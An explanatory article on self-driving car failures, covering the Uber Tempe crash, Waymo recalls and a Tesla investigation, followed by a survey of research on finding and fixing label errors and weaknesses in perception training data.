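On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Street lamps lit the road, but she was wearing a dark coat and crossing where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The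 system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. It continued to detect her until impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (from lidar, as are the rest) | Stationary |
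| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

These labels led to bad predictions because of two programmed rules. First, the system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane, while an unknown object had no goal and counted as stationary. Second, the system discarded an object's past positions whenever its class changed, so with each new label it treated the woman as an object that had just appeared. When a label lasted long enough for the system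 to collect some positions, the goal for that class led it to predict that she would move along the road, although she was walking across it. The system could predict crossing outside a crosswalk, but only for an object that it continually classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

A program that ignored the labels and kept the positions would have had about four seconds of data showing sideways movement, which could have been enough to stop the car in time. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand, and it needed about 42 metres to stop, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking.

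Another rule took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. In an emergency, the system held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. It said it was worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. After the one-second delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down towards her phone. The car was travelling at about 63 km/h when it hit the woman, who died.

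The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began, and the police calculated that it could brake at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If the brakes took a fifth of a second to respond, braking fully at once would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 km/h.

The NTSB did not specify in its technical description whether the classifier was a trained network, though classifiers in self-driving cars of that period usually were. If this one was, programmed logic that needed stable labels was relying on an unstable learned output. Engineers could read the rules about past positions and delayed braking, and each rule had some justification, but the rules became dangerous when applied to a label that kept changing.

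The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. It listed the system's failures to classify the woman and predict her path among the limitations that Uber had not managed adequately, but did not name either as the probable cause.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, a separate safety channel that Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. The two companies said that their radars might have interfered with each other and that the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but the NTSB still concluded that disabling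 Volvo's braking had removed a layer of redundancy. Uber afterwards made three repairs that didn't require a better classifier. It left Volvo's braking on, kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and let the car brake hard to soften a crash it couldn't prevent.

### School buses and a repair in doubt

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has left a longer record through its recalls. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so a recall mainly means new software or new limits on where the cars drive. The report has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, so readers have to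 infer the cause from the company's descriptions of the fault and the remedy.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, dated 10 December 2025 and covering 3,067 vehicles, Waymo acknowledged that its cars had stopped or begun to stop for such buses and then driven on too soon. According to Waymo, a software feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, began causing this behaviour after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off.

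This is a new error of the kind seen in experiments after updates, and it appeared in a feature the engineers hadn't meant to change. By Waymo's account, the fault was in prediction and planning, since the cars had evidently recognised the buses, but Waymo doesn't disclose whether the predictor was a trained network. Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September, found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events, and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

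The August release may not explain all the violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, three months before the release. The Austin school district had documented 23 by January 2026, and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. The case that first prompted a federal investigation also looked different from a car waiting too briefly. NHTSA's letter opening the investigation described a car that came out of a side street and passed in front of the stopped bus.

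On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a formal query into whether the repair had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the recall, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that NHTSA also wants to establish what caused them. The repair may have fixed only part of the original fault, or several faults may produce the same behaviour. The violations in Atlanta make the second explanation more likely, if any of them did happen before August.

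Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation normally requires a camera on the bus and police who follow up the recording, and schools were closed for part of that time.

### Water, cones and police officers

The flooded-road recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo's 6 May filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting the water. That description points to a wrong decision, but perception may also have contributed, because a car that has detected water still has to estimate how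 deep it is. Waymo didn't reveal whether its software had tried to do so.

Graceful degradation wasn't enough here. Waymo's first remedy was to shrink the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when flooding was possible. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed. Such a restriction makes the service less useful, but unlike retraining, it doesn't change how the software behaves on other roads.

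The construction-zone recall involved both perception and planning. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026, amended 2 July), covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars didn't recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. One passenger, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, said that his car sped up past the construction signs and that police chased it.

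Waymo attributed the May events to its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If a car steers between cones to avoid a lorry, engineers need to change how its planner weighs one danger against another, whereas if it doesn't recognise the cones, they need to improve its perception. Waymo's update addressed both faults and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and started to return cars to freeways on 25 June.

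On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Associated Press, in The Straits Times). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also pointed out that the new incidents had come after corrective actions for the similar ones in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, CBS News). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too.

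*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Waymo had no remedy yet, reported no collisions, and did not attribute the problem to perception or planning in its public statement. The other concerns traffic directed by hand by police officers and emergency workers. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished installing the update for this second recall on 6 November.

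*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the filings on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, is less authoritative but gives further details. It reports a fleet of 4,488 vehicles and 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. It dates the collision to 8 May 2026 and says the car stopped when an officer signalled, then rolled forward into another vehicle after crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer. If that is right, the car detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but stopped acting on it. Uber's system had also discarded useful information about something it had detected. A better detector might have helped in both cases, but so would a rule for what information to keep.

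### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The federal investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns perception much more directly. The system steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, using cameras without radar or lidar. A runtime monitor, which Tesla calls degradation detection, is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and alert the driver. NHTSA began investigating in 2024, after a car using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before any recall, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*, a French-language article based on Reuters. The case covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal and two with injuries, and NHTSA planned to review six more incidents.

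Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's preliminary conclusions. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's visibility monitor did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. The driving system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An improved monitor that Tesla released after the fatal crash would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

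A common-cause failure would explain this pattern. If the monitor judges visibility from the same cameras as the detector, glare can disable both at once. Glare and dust hardly affect radar, so it would be a more independent channel, but Tesla dropped it in 2021. NHTSA seems interested in that decision. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 requests, one of them for material connected with an internal document about radar, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek. Tesla had until 12 August to answer. No recall or other outcome seems to have followed by November, so these remain an investigator's concerns rather than a formal finding of a defect.

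### Judging a fleet by its crashes

People who think self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers can reply that a list of recalls proves very little. Nobody can explain exactly why a human driver failed to look left at a junction either, and insurers set premiums from drivers' records without asking for such explanations. A crash rate includes failures from any cause, even causes no engineer thought of, which a monitor for known weaknesses would miss. People also drive past stopped school buses, and Waymo can correct a mistake in its whole fleet within weeks, which is impossible with millions of human drivers. If an unexplained system injures far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until somebody can explain its decisions will leave more people injured.

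Waymo claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A year earlier, the company claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR also reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

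Waymo produced the percentages itself, and they depend on which human drivers and which roads it compares its cars with. Some outside evidence is also favorable. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company also put many more cars on the road. The falling rate doesn't by itself show how the cars compare with human drivers.

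A crash in Santa Monica illustrates the defenders' argument. On 23 January 2026, a girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near her school. According to Waymo's statement, which Blad quotes, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 (from 27 km/h to under 10) before it hit her. She had minor injuries. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. But the model assumes that the human driver starts at the same speed as the car. A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going slower, and NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools.

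A safe driving record is much stronger evidence about common crashes than about rare ones. According to NPR, NHTSA put Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with 2 million more every week. At that pace the total would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, and it is probably higher because the fleet has grown. Americans drive very roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so average human drivers would cause about three deaths over 240 million miles and would have about a 5 per cent chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be only just convincing as evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than average drivers. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash there. The company's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the cars driving themselves, none of which involved the car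 hitting a pedestrian.

Crash rates also leave out most of the events that led to Waymo's recalls. The school-bus violations and closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so a fleet could repeat them for years while its injury figures improved. A child might step out in front of one of those buses only once in many thousands of violations, but the violations give engineers a chance to repair the fault before that happens. Crash rates also depend on complete reporting. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and Jalopnik quotes the agency's view that this could have led to under-reporting.

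Software updates also make the crash record harder to interpret, because the total of 240 million miles combines many versions. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about eight weeks, or about 16 million miles at the 2025 pace. Average human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so a single version is replaced before its crash record can provide more than almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The earlier miles were poor evidence about the August release because it behaved differently around school buses. California's regulator wants evidence of specific abilities rather than a better average. Before it lets Waymo's driverless cars back onto freeways, it wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

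## Studies of finding and repairing faults in training data

If a trained network overlooks the cones around a construction zone, engineers cannot open it and add a rule about cones, but they can change the training examples and retrain it. Deciding which examples to collect, label, correct, add or remove is called data curation. It is the closest engineers can come to editing a learned system's behaviour, but it is indirect, because retraining also changes decisions they wanted to keep.

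A team that looks for a detector's weaknesses before checking the labels will mistake some annotation errors for detector errors and overlook people whom both the annotators and the detector missed.

### Turning the operational design domain into a list

A requirement to collect data in varied weather, like the one that puzzled an engineer in the interviews, is usable only if it lists the conditions, so that the team can count examples of each. Published vocabularies help with making such a list. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites two, the international standard ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883.

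Suppose a team's operational design domain (ODD) has 6 kinds of weather, 4 light levels, 5 road types and 8 classes of object. That makes 6 × 4 × 5 × 8 = 960 combinations. Adding 3 ranges of distance and 3 degrees of occlusion (how much of the object is hidden) raises the total to 8,640. The man in the dark coat belongs to one of them: dry weather, dusk, city street, pedestrian, middle distance, fully visible.

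If the team wants 100 test examples of each combination, it needs 864,000 labelled objects. Even if the detector finds all 100, the test shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that its miss rate for that combination is below about 3 per cent. Some combinations are also much rarer than others. Suppose 1 per cent of driving happens in snow, 5 per cent in darkness and 20 per cent on country roads, and that 1 object in 5,000 is a wheelchair user, a third of objects are far away and a tenth are mostly hidden. If these are independent, one object in 1.5 billion has all six properties. The list also omits clothing, and ten more yes-or-no conditions would bring it to 8.8 million combinations.

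*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) holds that nobody can enumerate every driving situation and that tests need to cover only the essential ones. Carmakers already use classification trees, which divide each condition into a few classes and combine them systematically, but the paper considers an operational design domain too complex for a tree.

Software testers often reduce the number of cases by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. The list above has only 341 pairs, such as "snow and wheelchair user", and each labelled object counts towards 15 of them. However, this method can miss a weakness that needs three conditions at once. Teams can also rank conditions by expected harm. If a fleet passes 1,000,000 cyclists a year in dry daylight and misses 0.01 per cent of them, it misses 100. If it passes 20,000 pedestrians on wet streets at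 dusk and misses 2 per cent, it misses 400, so wet streets at dusk rank higher.

A list can be incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures of coverage proposed by de Gelder and others. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded drives cover. The second is how much of the recorded driving fits the team's categories, which could have revealed that nobody had listed electric scooters.

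The order of the checks matters here too. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) turns objectives from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, into two steps and applies them to simulated near-collisions between aircraft. The first step checks whether the data reflect how conditions are distributed across the ODD, and the second checks whether the data are complete. Filling a gap found in the first step changes the mix of combinations, so a team that checked completeness first would have to check it again.

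*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) adds the sensors to the description of a dataset, because their type and position determine what the data can show. Pictures from a camera on a different kind of vehicle may be of limited use for a passenger car, so a team could fill all 8,640 boxes on its list with pictures that don't suit its own camera. A full list confirms only that the pictures exist, not that their labels are right or that a network trained on them will detect people.

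### How many labels are wrong?

Most work on faults in training data builds on *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound, and people then checked the flagged labels and found that 51 per cent were wrong. From this, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set. These are lower limits because the algorithm doesn't flag every error.

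Those labels name a whole picture or text. In a detection dataset, an annotator can also place a box badly or forget one, and training treats an unboxed person as background. Suppose the training pictures contain 100 people who look much like the man at dusk, and annotators boxed 42 of them. As with the inconsistently labelled electric scooters, training pushes the score towards the share of positive labels, which here is 0.42. Missing boxes can therefore produce this score even if the network has no fault.

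Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012. They took 1,497 images with 896 pedestrian boxes and had several people search each image for anyone unmarked. For each candidate, 11 people then judged whether it was a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing. They asked more people when the answers disagreed. They excluded very small figures and regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately not labelled, and found 228 pedestrians without a box and 156 whose box fitted badly.

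The study's headline figure, that at least 18 per cent of pedestrian labels were missing or misplaced, covers people at least 25 pixels tall on whom the annotators largely agreed. For people at least 40 pixels tall, the study's counts give about 13 per cent, so "at least" is slightly too strong. But people who appear small in the image matter on fast roads. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 25 pixels tall is 68 metres away, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 100 km/h.

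A separate check in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Correcting the labels of 97 KITTI images by hand raised the number of boxes across all classes from 566 to 955.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four datasets. The table gives the number of missing boxes as a percentage of the original number.

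| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Missing, all objects | Missing, at least 40 pixels tall and clearly recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 36,781 | 51,487 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 31,561 | 34,262 | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| KITTI (driving) | 39,597 | 63,348 | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 62,649 | 65,856 | 8.4% | 3.6% |

The last two columns differ so much because most of the missing objects are small or hard to make out. KITTI's figure is also large because it includes regions that its makers chose not to label, which means that much of it reflects a stricter convention rather than carelessness. Wrong classes were rare in every dataset, at 2.6 per cent or less. Experts who reviewed a sample of the corrected KITTI labels found that they still missed 11.6 per cent of visible objects, down from 41.5 per cent.

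### What correcting labels achieves

Penquitt and colleagues retrained three detectors on the new labels. On KITTI, the detectors' average precision rose by 28 to 34 points when measured against the new labels and fell by 36 to 44 points against the old ones. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the detectors had mainly learned a different convention about what to box.

Cityscapes is a better test because the researchers kept the original training labels and only added missing objects. Average precision rose modestly, by 0.4 to 1.5 points, on the new labels and changed by between −0.5 and +0.7 points on the old ones. The researchers acknowledge that an independent evaluation would need a third set of labels. A change in average precision also doesn't show how many objects the retrained detector misses that it detected before.

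Correcting the test set may matter more for safety. Northcutt and colleagues found that corrections left the ranking of models unchanged, and rankings in the four detection datasets also stayed largely stable. But a carmaker needs to know how many people its detector misses, which matters more than whether a rival's detector misses more. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators boxed 900. The detector finds 880 of those but only 40 of the other 100, because people who are hard for annotators to spot are often hard for a detector too. The measured miss rate is 20 in 900, or 2.2 per cent, but the true rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8 per cent.

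Software can help find labelling errors, but less well than its developers had hoped. The simplest method lists every box a detector drew where no label exists, most confident first. On real errors, this method beat three purpose-built methods on all four datasets, although those three had done well on errors researchers planted. On Cityscapes, at its best setting, the simple method found 44 per cent of the errors, and 72 per cent of its alarms were false.

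Low-effort corrections can make a dataset worse. In their 2025 work on KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", which introduced several hundred errors, more than it removed. Splitting the question in two and asking more people about doubtful cases gave better labels, but in the full procedure the judgements alone took about two minutes of human time per box.

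Letting the detector correct its own labels takes even less human work. The rules in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) add a missing box when the model's score there exceeds 0.9, and delete boxes classed as spurious. Without human review, such rules could reinforce the detector's weaknesses. A man who scores 0.42 would never gain a box, and if an annotator had already boxed him, the rules might class that box as spurious and delete it.

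### Grouping the failures

With reliable labels, a team can list the objects its detector misses and look for what they have in common. Researchers use the term "weak slice" for a group that shares a trait and has a high error rate. Finding weak slices is harder for detectors than for classifiers because a miss may depend on the relations between objects. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks for slice-finding methods mostly concern whole images.

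In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from traits that safety experts have listed for the ODD, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. Few datasets record these traits, so they label each object using CLIP, a second network that scores how well a picture matches a description. A program then searches for single traits and pairs of traits for which the error rate is at least 1.5 times the average.

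CLIP makes mistakes, which dilute the very differences the search depends on. Suppose the detector misses 20 per cent of people in dark coats and 4 per cent of everyone else. If only 60 per cent of the people CLIP labels "dark coat" are wearing one, the miss rate in that group appears to be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 4 = 13.6 per cent. If CLIP is right about 95 per cent of the people it labels "no dark coat", their rate appears to be 4.8 per cent. Gannamaneni and colleagues work backwards. With *a* and *b* as the two apparent rates and *p* and *q* as the shares of correct labels in the two groups,

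true rate = (*aq* − *b*(1 − *p*)) / (*p* + *q* − 1) = (13.6 × 0.95 − 4.8 × 0.4) / 0.55 = 20 per cent.

People have to check only about 60 pictures per trait to estimate *p* and *q*. The formula assumes that the detector does no worse on the people CLIP mislabels, and the researchers found that this isn't always true. The assumption probably fails at dusk, when poor light makes the coat hard to identify and the man hard to detect.

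The method was tested on 202,599 celebrity portraits whose true traits were known. A classifier that should have answered "person" every time was right for 94 per cent of them, but it often answered "artifact" for people wearing hats. Its true error rate for women in hats was 69 per cent. The estimate from CLIP's raw labels was 38 per cent, and the correction raised it to 61 per cent. Three rival methods, which group pictures by similarity without a list of traits, also found groups with high error rates, but people who inspected those groups could hardly tell what the pictures had in common. One of these methods put 64 per cent of all the misclassified pictures into its first group, so an engineer could not tell from that group which pictures to collect.

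A list can't reveal a trait that nobody put on it. Gannamaneni and colleagues concede that the rival methods could find more novel weaknesses if someone could describe those weaknesses. *VISLIX* (2025) compared two tools on the same car detector, and both picked out pictures with aeroplanes, buses and motorcycles. That agreement is encouraging, but one of the tools first produced nine groups, which the researchers reduced to three by discarding inconsistent groups and merging duplicates.

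Automated searches can also report too many weaknesses. *HiBug2* (2025) combined traits three at a time and reported between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices in each of four detectors. In any such search, some slices will look weak only by chance. If a detector misses 2 per cent of objects everywhere and a team tests it on 50 objects for each of the 8,640 combinations, about 150 combinations will show a miss rate of 8 per cent or more. A team should confirm a weakness on new pictures before it pays to collect more training data.

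The worst-performing tenth of slices overlapped by 86 per cent on average between the four detectors, compared with 31 per cent between three classifiers. The researchers think some situations are inherently hard for detectors. If so, extra data may help less in those situations than the size of the weakness suggests, and a second camera detector would add little redundancy.

### Choosing what to collect

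A fleet records far more than anyone can label, so the team has to choose which examples to label. Researchers call this active learning. *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026) lists the usual strategies: pick at random, pick what the model is least sure about, pick examples that differ as much as possible from those already labelled, or combine the last two. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the scores *p* for the classes. It is 0.69 when two classes score 0.5 each and 0.20 when they score 0.95 and 0.05. A confident mistake, such as classifying a man as a lamp post, therefore has low entropy and gets low priority for labelling.

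Choosing images by similarity avoids that problem. In *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) measure how closely the objects in a training set resemble those in a target set, without training a detector. They use the measure to evaluate selection methods and to choose representative validation sets, and they tested it on three driving datasets. A team could use its own collected misses as the target set to find, for example, more pictures like the one of the man taken for a lamp post.

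*Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) directly compares active learning with random selection, though for a path-planning network rather than a detector.

| Share of scenes used | Path error, random | Path error, chosen | Collision rate, random | Collision rate, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 m | 0.82 m | 0.67% | 0.30% |
| 20% | 0.82 m | 0.73 m | 0.54% | 0.28% |
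| 30% | 0.78 m | 0.61 m | 0.37% | 0.21% |

Most of the fall in collisions came from starting with a varied first batch. With that step alone, the collision rate at 30 per cent was 0.23. Looking for valuable scenes afterwards lowered it only slightly, to 0.21, but reduced the path error more.

For 3D object detection, *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) combined uncertainty with practical clues such as an object's distance. A detector trained on 24 per cent of KITTI's samples matched the average precision of one trained on all of them. The result shows how much labelling a team could save, but not that the detector got better at detecting anything rare.

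Improving results for one class can worsen them for another. In *TSceneJAL* (2024), a method for choosing KITTI scenes outperformed the other methods overall but did slightly worse than random choice on cars, the most common class. According to the National Academies report, training keeps the overall error low by trading worse results on rare cases for better ones on common cases. Suppose a change to the weights would lower the loss on dusk pictures by 0.5 and raise it on all others by 0.01. If dusk pictures make up 1 per cent of the training set, the change would raise the average loss by 0.0049 (0.0099 − 0.005), so training does not make it. If the team raises their share to 10 per cent, the same change would lower the average loss by 0.041 (0.05 − 0.009), so training makes it and the detector gets a little worse in daylight.

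Establishing whether a particular batch of pictures helped takes a lot of computing time. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues put the time to train one detector on driving data at up to 282 hours on a graphics processor. Because repeated runs differ by chance, a team might train five detectors with the new pictures and five without. At 282 hours each, these ten runs would take one processor almost four months.

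### Generated pictures

Some scenes are so rare that teams can collect hardly any real data on them, so they turn to simulation, as some of the engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues did. A simulator can generate as many images as needed of a wheelchair user in snow at night, and it can label her with an exact bounding box even when a van hides most of her body.

Simulated training pictures may not match what the camera will record, a problem the National Academies report calls sim-to-real shift. A network might learn to recognise people in snow by some quirk of the rendering. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software that generates labelled camera and lidar data, and experiments with detectors for use on vehicles and on roadside posts. Performance depended strongly on whether training and test data shared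 a viewpoint and a setting, so a street scene rendered from lamp-post height is a poor substitute for one seen through a windscreen, even if the style of the pictures matches.

A convincing test of whether generated pictures help with rare cases such as snow would compare three detectors: one trained with no extra pictures, one with added generated snow scenes, and one with the few real snow scenes available. Engineers would then test all three on other real pictures, in snow and in ordinary weather. Good results on generated pictures would be weak evidence, since those pictures would share the quirks of the generated training scenes.

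### Tracing a decision back to its examples

In principle, an engineer could find which training pictures are responsible for the 0.42 score for the man at dusk by retraining without each picture in turn and seeing how the score changes. With 100,000 pictures and 282 hours per run, this would take one processor about 3,200 years.

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains the method for robots. Imagine giving one training example very slightly more weight, and work out how the trained weights would shift and how that would change the result of interest, *f*. The same calculation gives the approximate effect of removing the example *z*:

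change in *f* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ(*z*) measures how the loss on *z* changes with each weight, ∇*f* measures how the result changes with each weight, and *H* describes how the training loss curves around the final weights.

The 100 people who look like the man at dusk can serve as a toy case. Suppose the "network" is a single number that settles at the average of their labels. With 42 ones (boxed) and 58 zeros (unboxed), it gives 0.42. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature *H* is 1, and the formula predicts that removing one unboxed person will raise the score by 0.42/100 = 0.0042. The true change is 42/99 − 0.42, or about 0.00424. To raise the score to 0.5, the engineer could remove 16 of the unboxed people or, better, draw boxes around eight of them. No single picture caused the miss, and she would have learned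 little from a list of the "most influential" examples until she noticed that dozens of them shared the same fault.

In a real network with 100 million weights, *H* would be a table with 10¹⁶ entries, so programs have to approximate it. According to *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), most estimators need either a large calculation of this kind or a new set of gradients for every decision examined. The paper proposes doing the heavy computation in advance, after which examining each decision takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Training many networks on different subsets of the data gives better estimates, but *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) says this takes too much computation beyond simple tasks. It claims that data influence small and large models in consistent ways. If that holds for detectors, a small detector could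 replace the full network in these estimates.

Randomness in training limits what any of these methods can establish. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual methods don't properly account for differences between training runs on the same data. It tries to predict how an example affects the whole spread of results over repeated training. Some examples change that spread drastically but barely move the average. One such picture could leave the man's average score at 0.42 but make his score range from 0.3 to 0.54 between runs. Whether the car reports him would then depend on which run produced the model the manufacturer released.

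The methods are also hard to compare. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) cites benchmarks that show how difficult they are to evaluate across tasks and models. For now, tracing is a reasonable way to choose which labels to recheck first. Deleting the training images it identifies is likely to have side effects, because an image that lowers the detector's score for one person may be the reason it finds another.

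### Failures that nobody has found

Critics object that repairing a system through its training data fixes only failures someone has already found. The classification list contains only conditions that people thought of, the search for weak slices uses pictures they labelled, and tracing starts from a known mistake.

The usual reply is that a fleet will keep encountering new examples of rare situations, which can be used for the continuous retraining that the National Academies report calls for. If 10,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day, a situation that arises once in 4 million kilometres occurs about every two days, and the team could have 100 examples in about seven months.

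That estimate assumes the cars detect every case. They can't upload everything, so software selects what to save, for example after hard braking, when a driver takes over, or when the camera and lidar give conflicting results. If those triggers catch a tenth of the cases, collecting the same 100 examples takes five and a half years.

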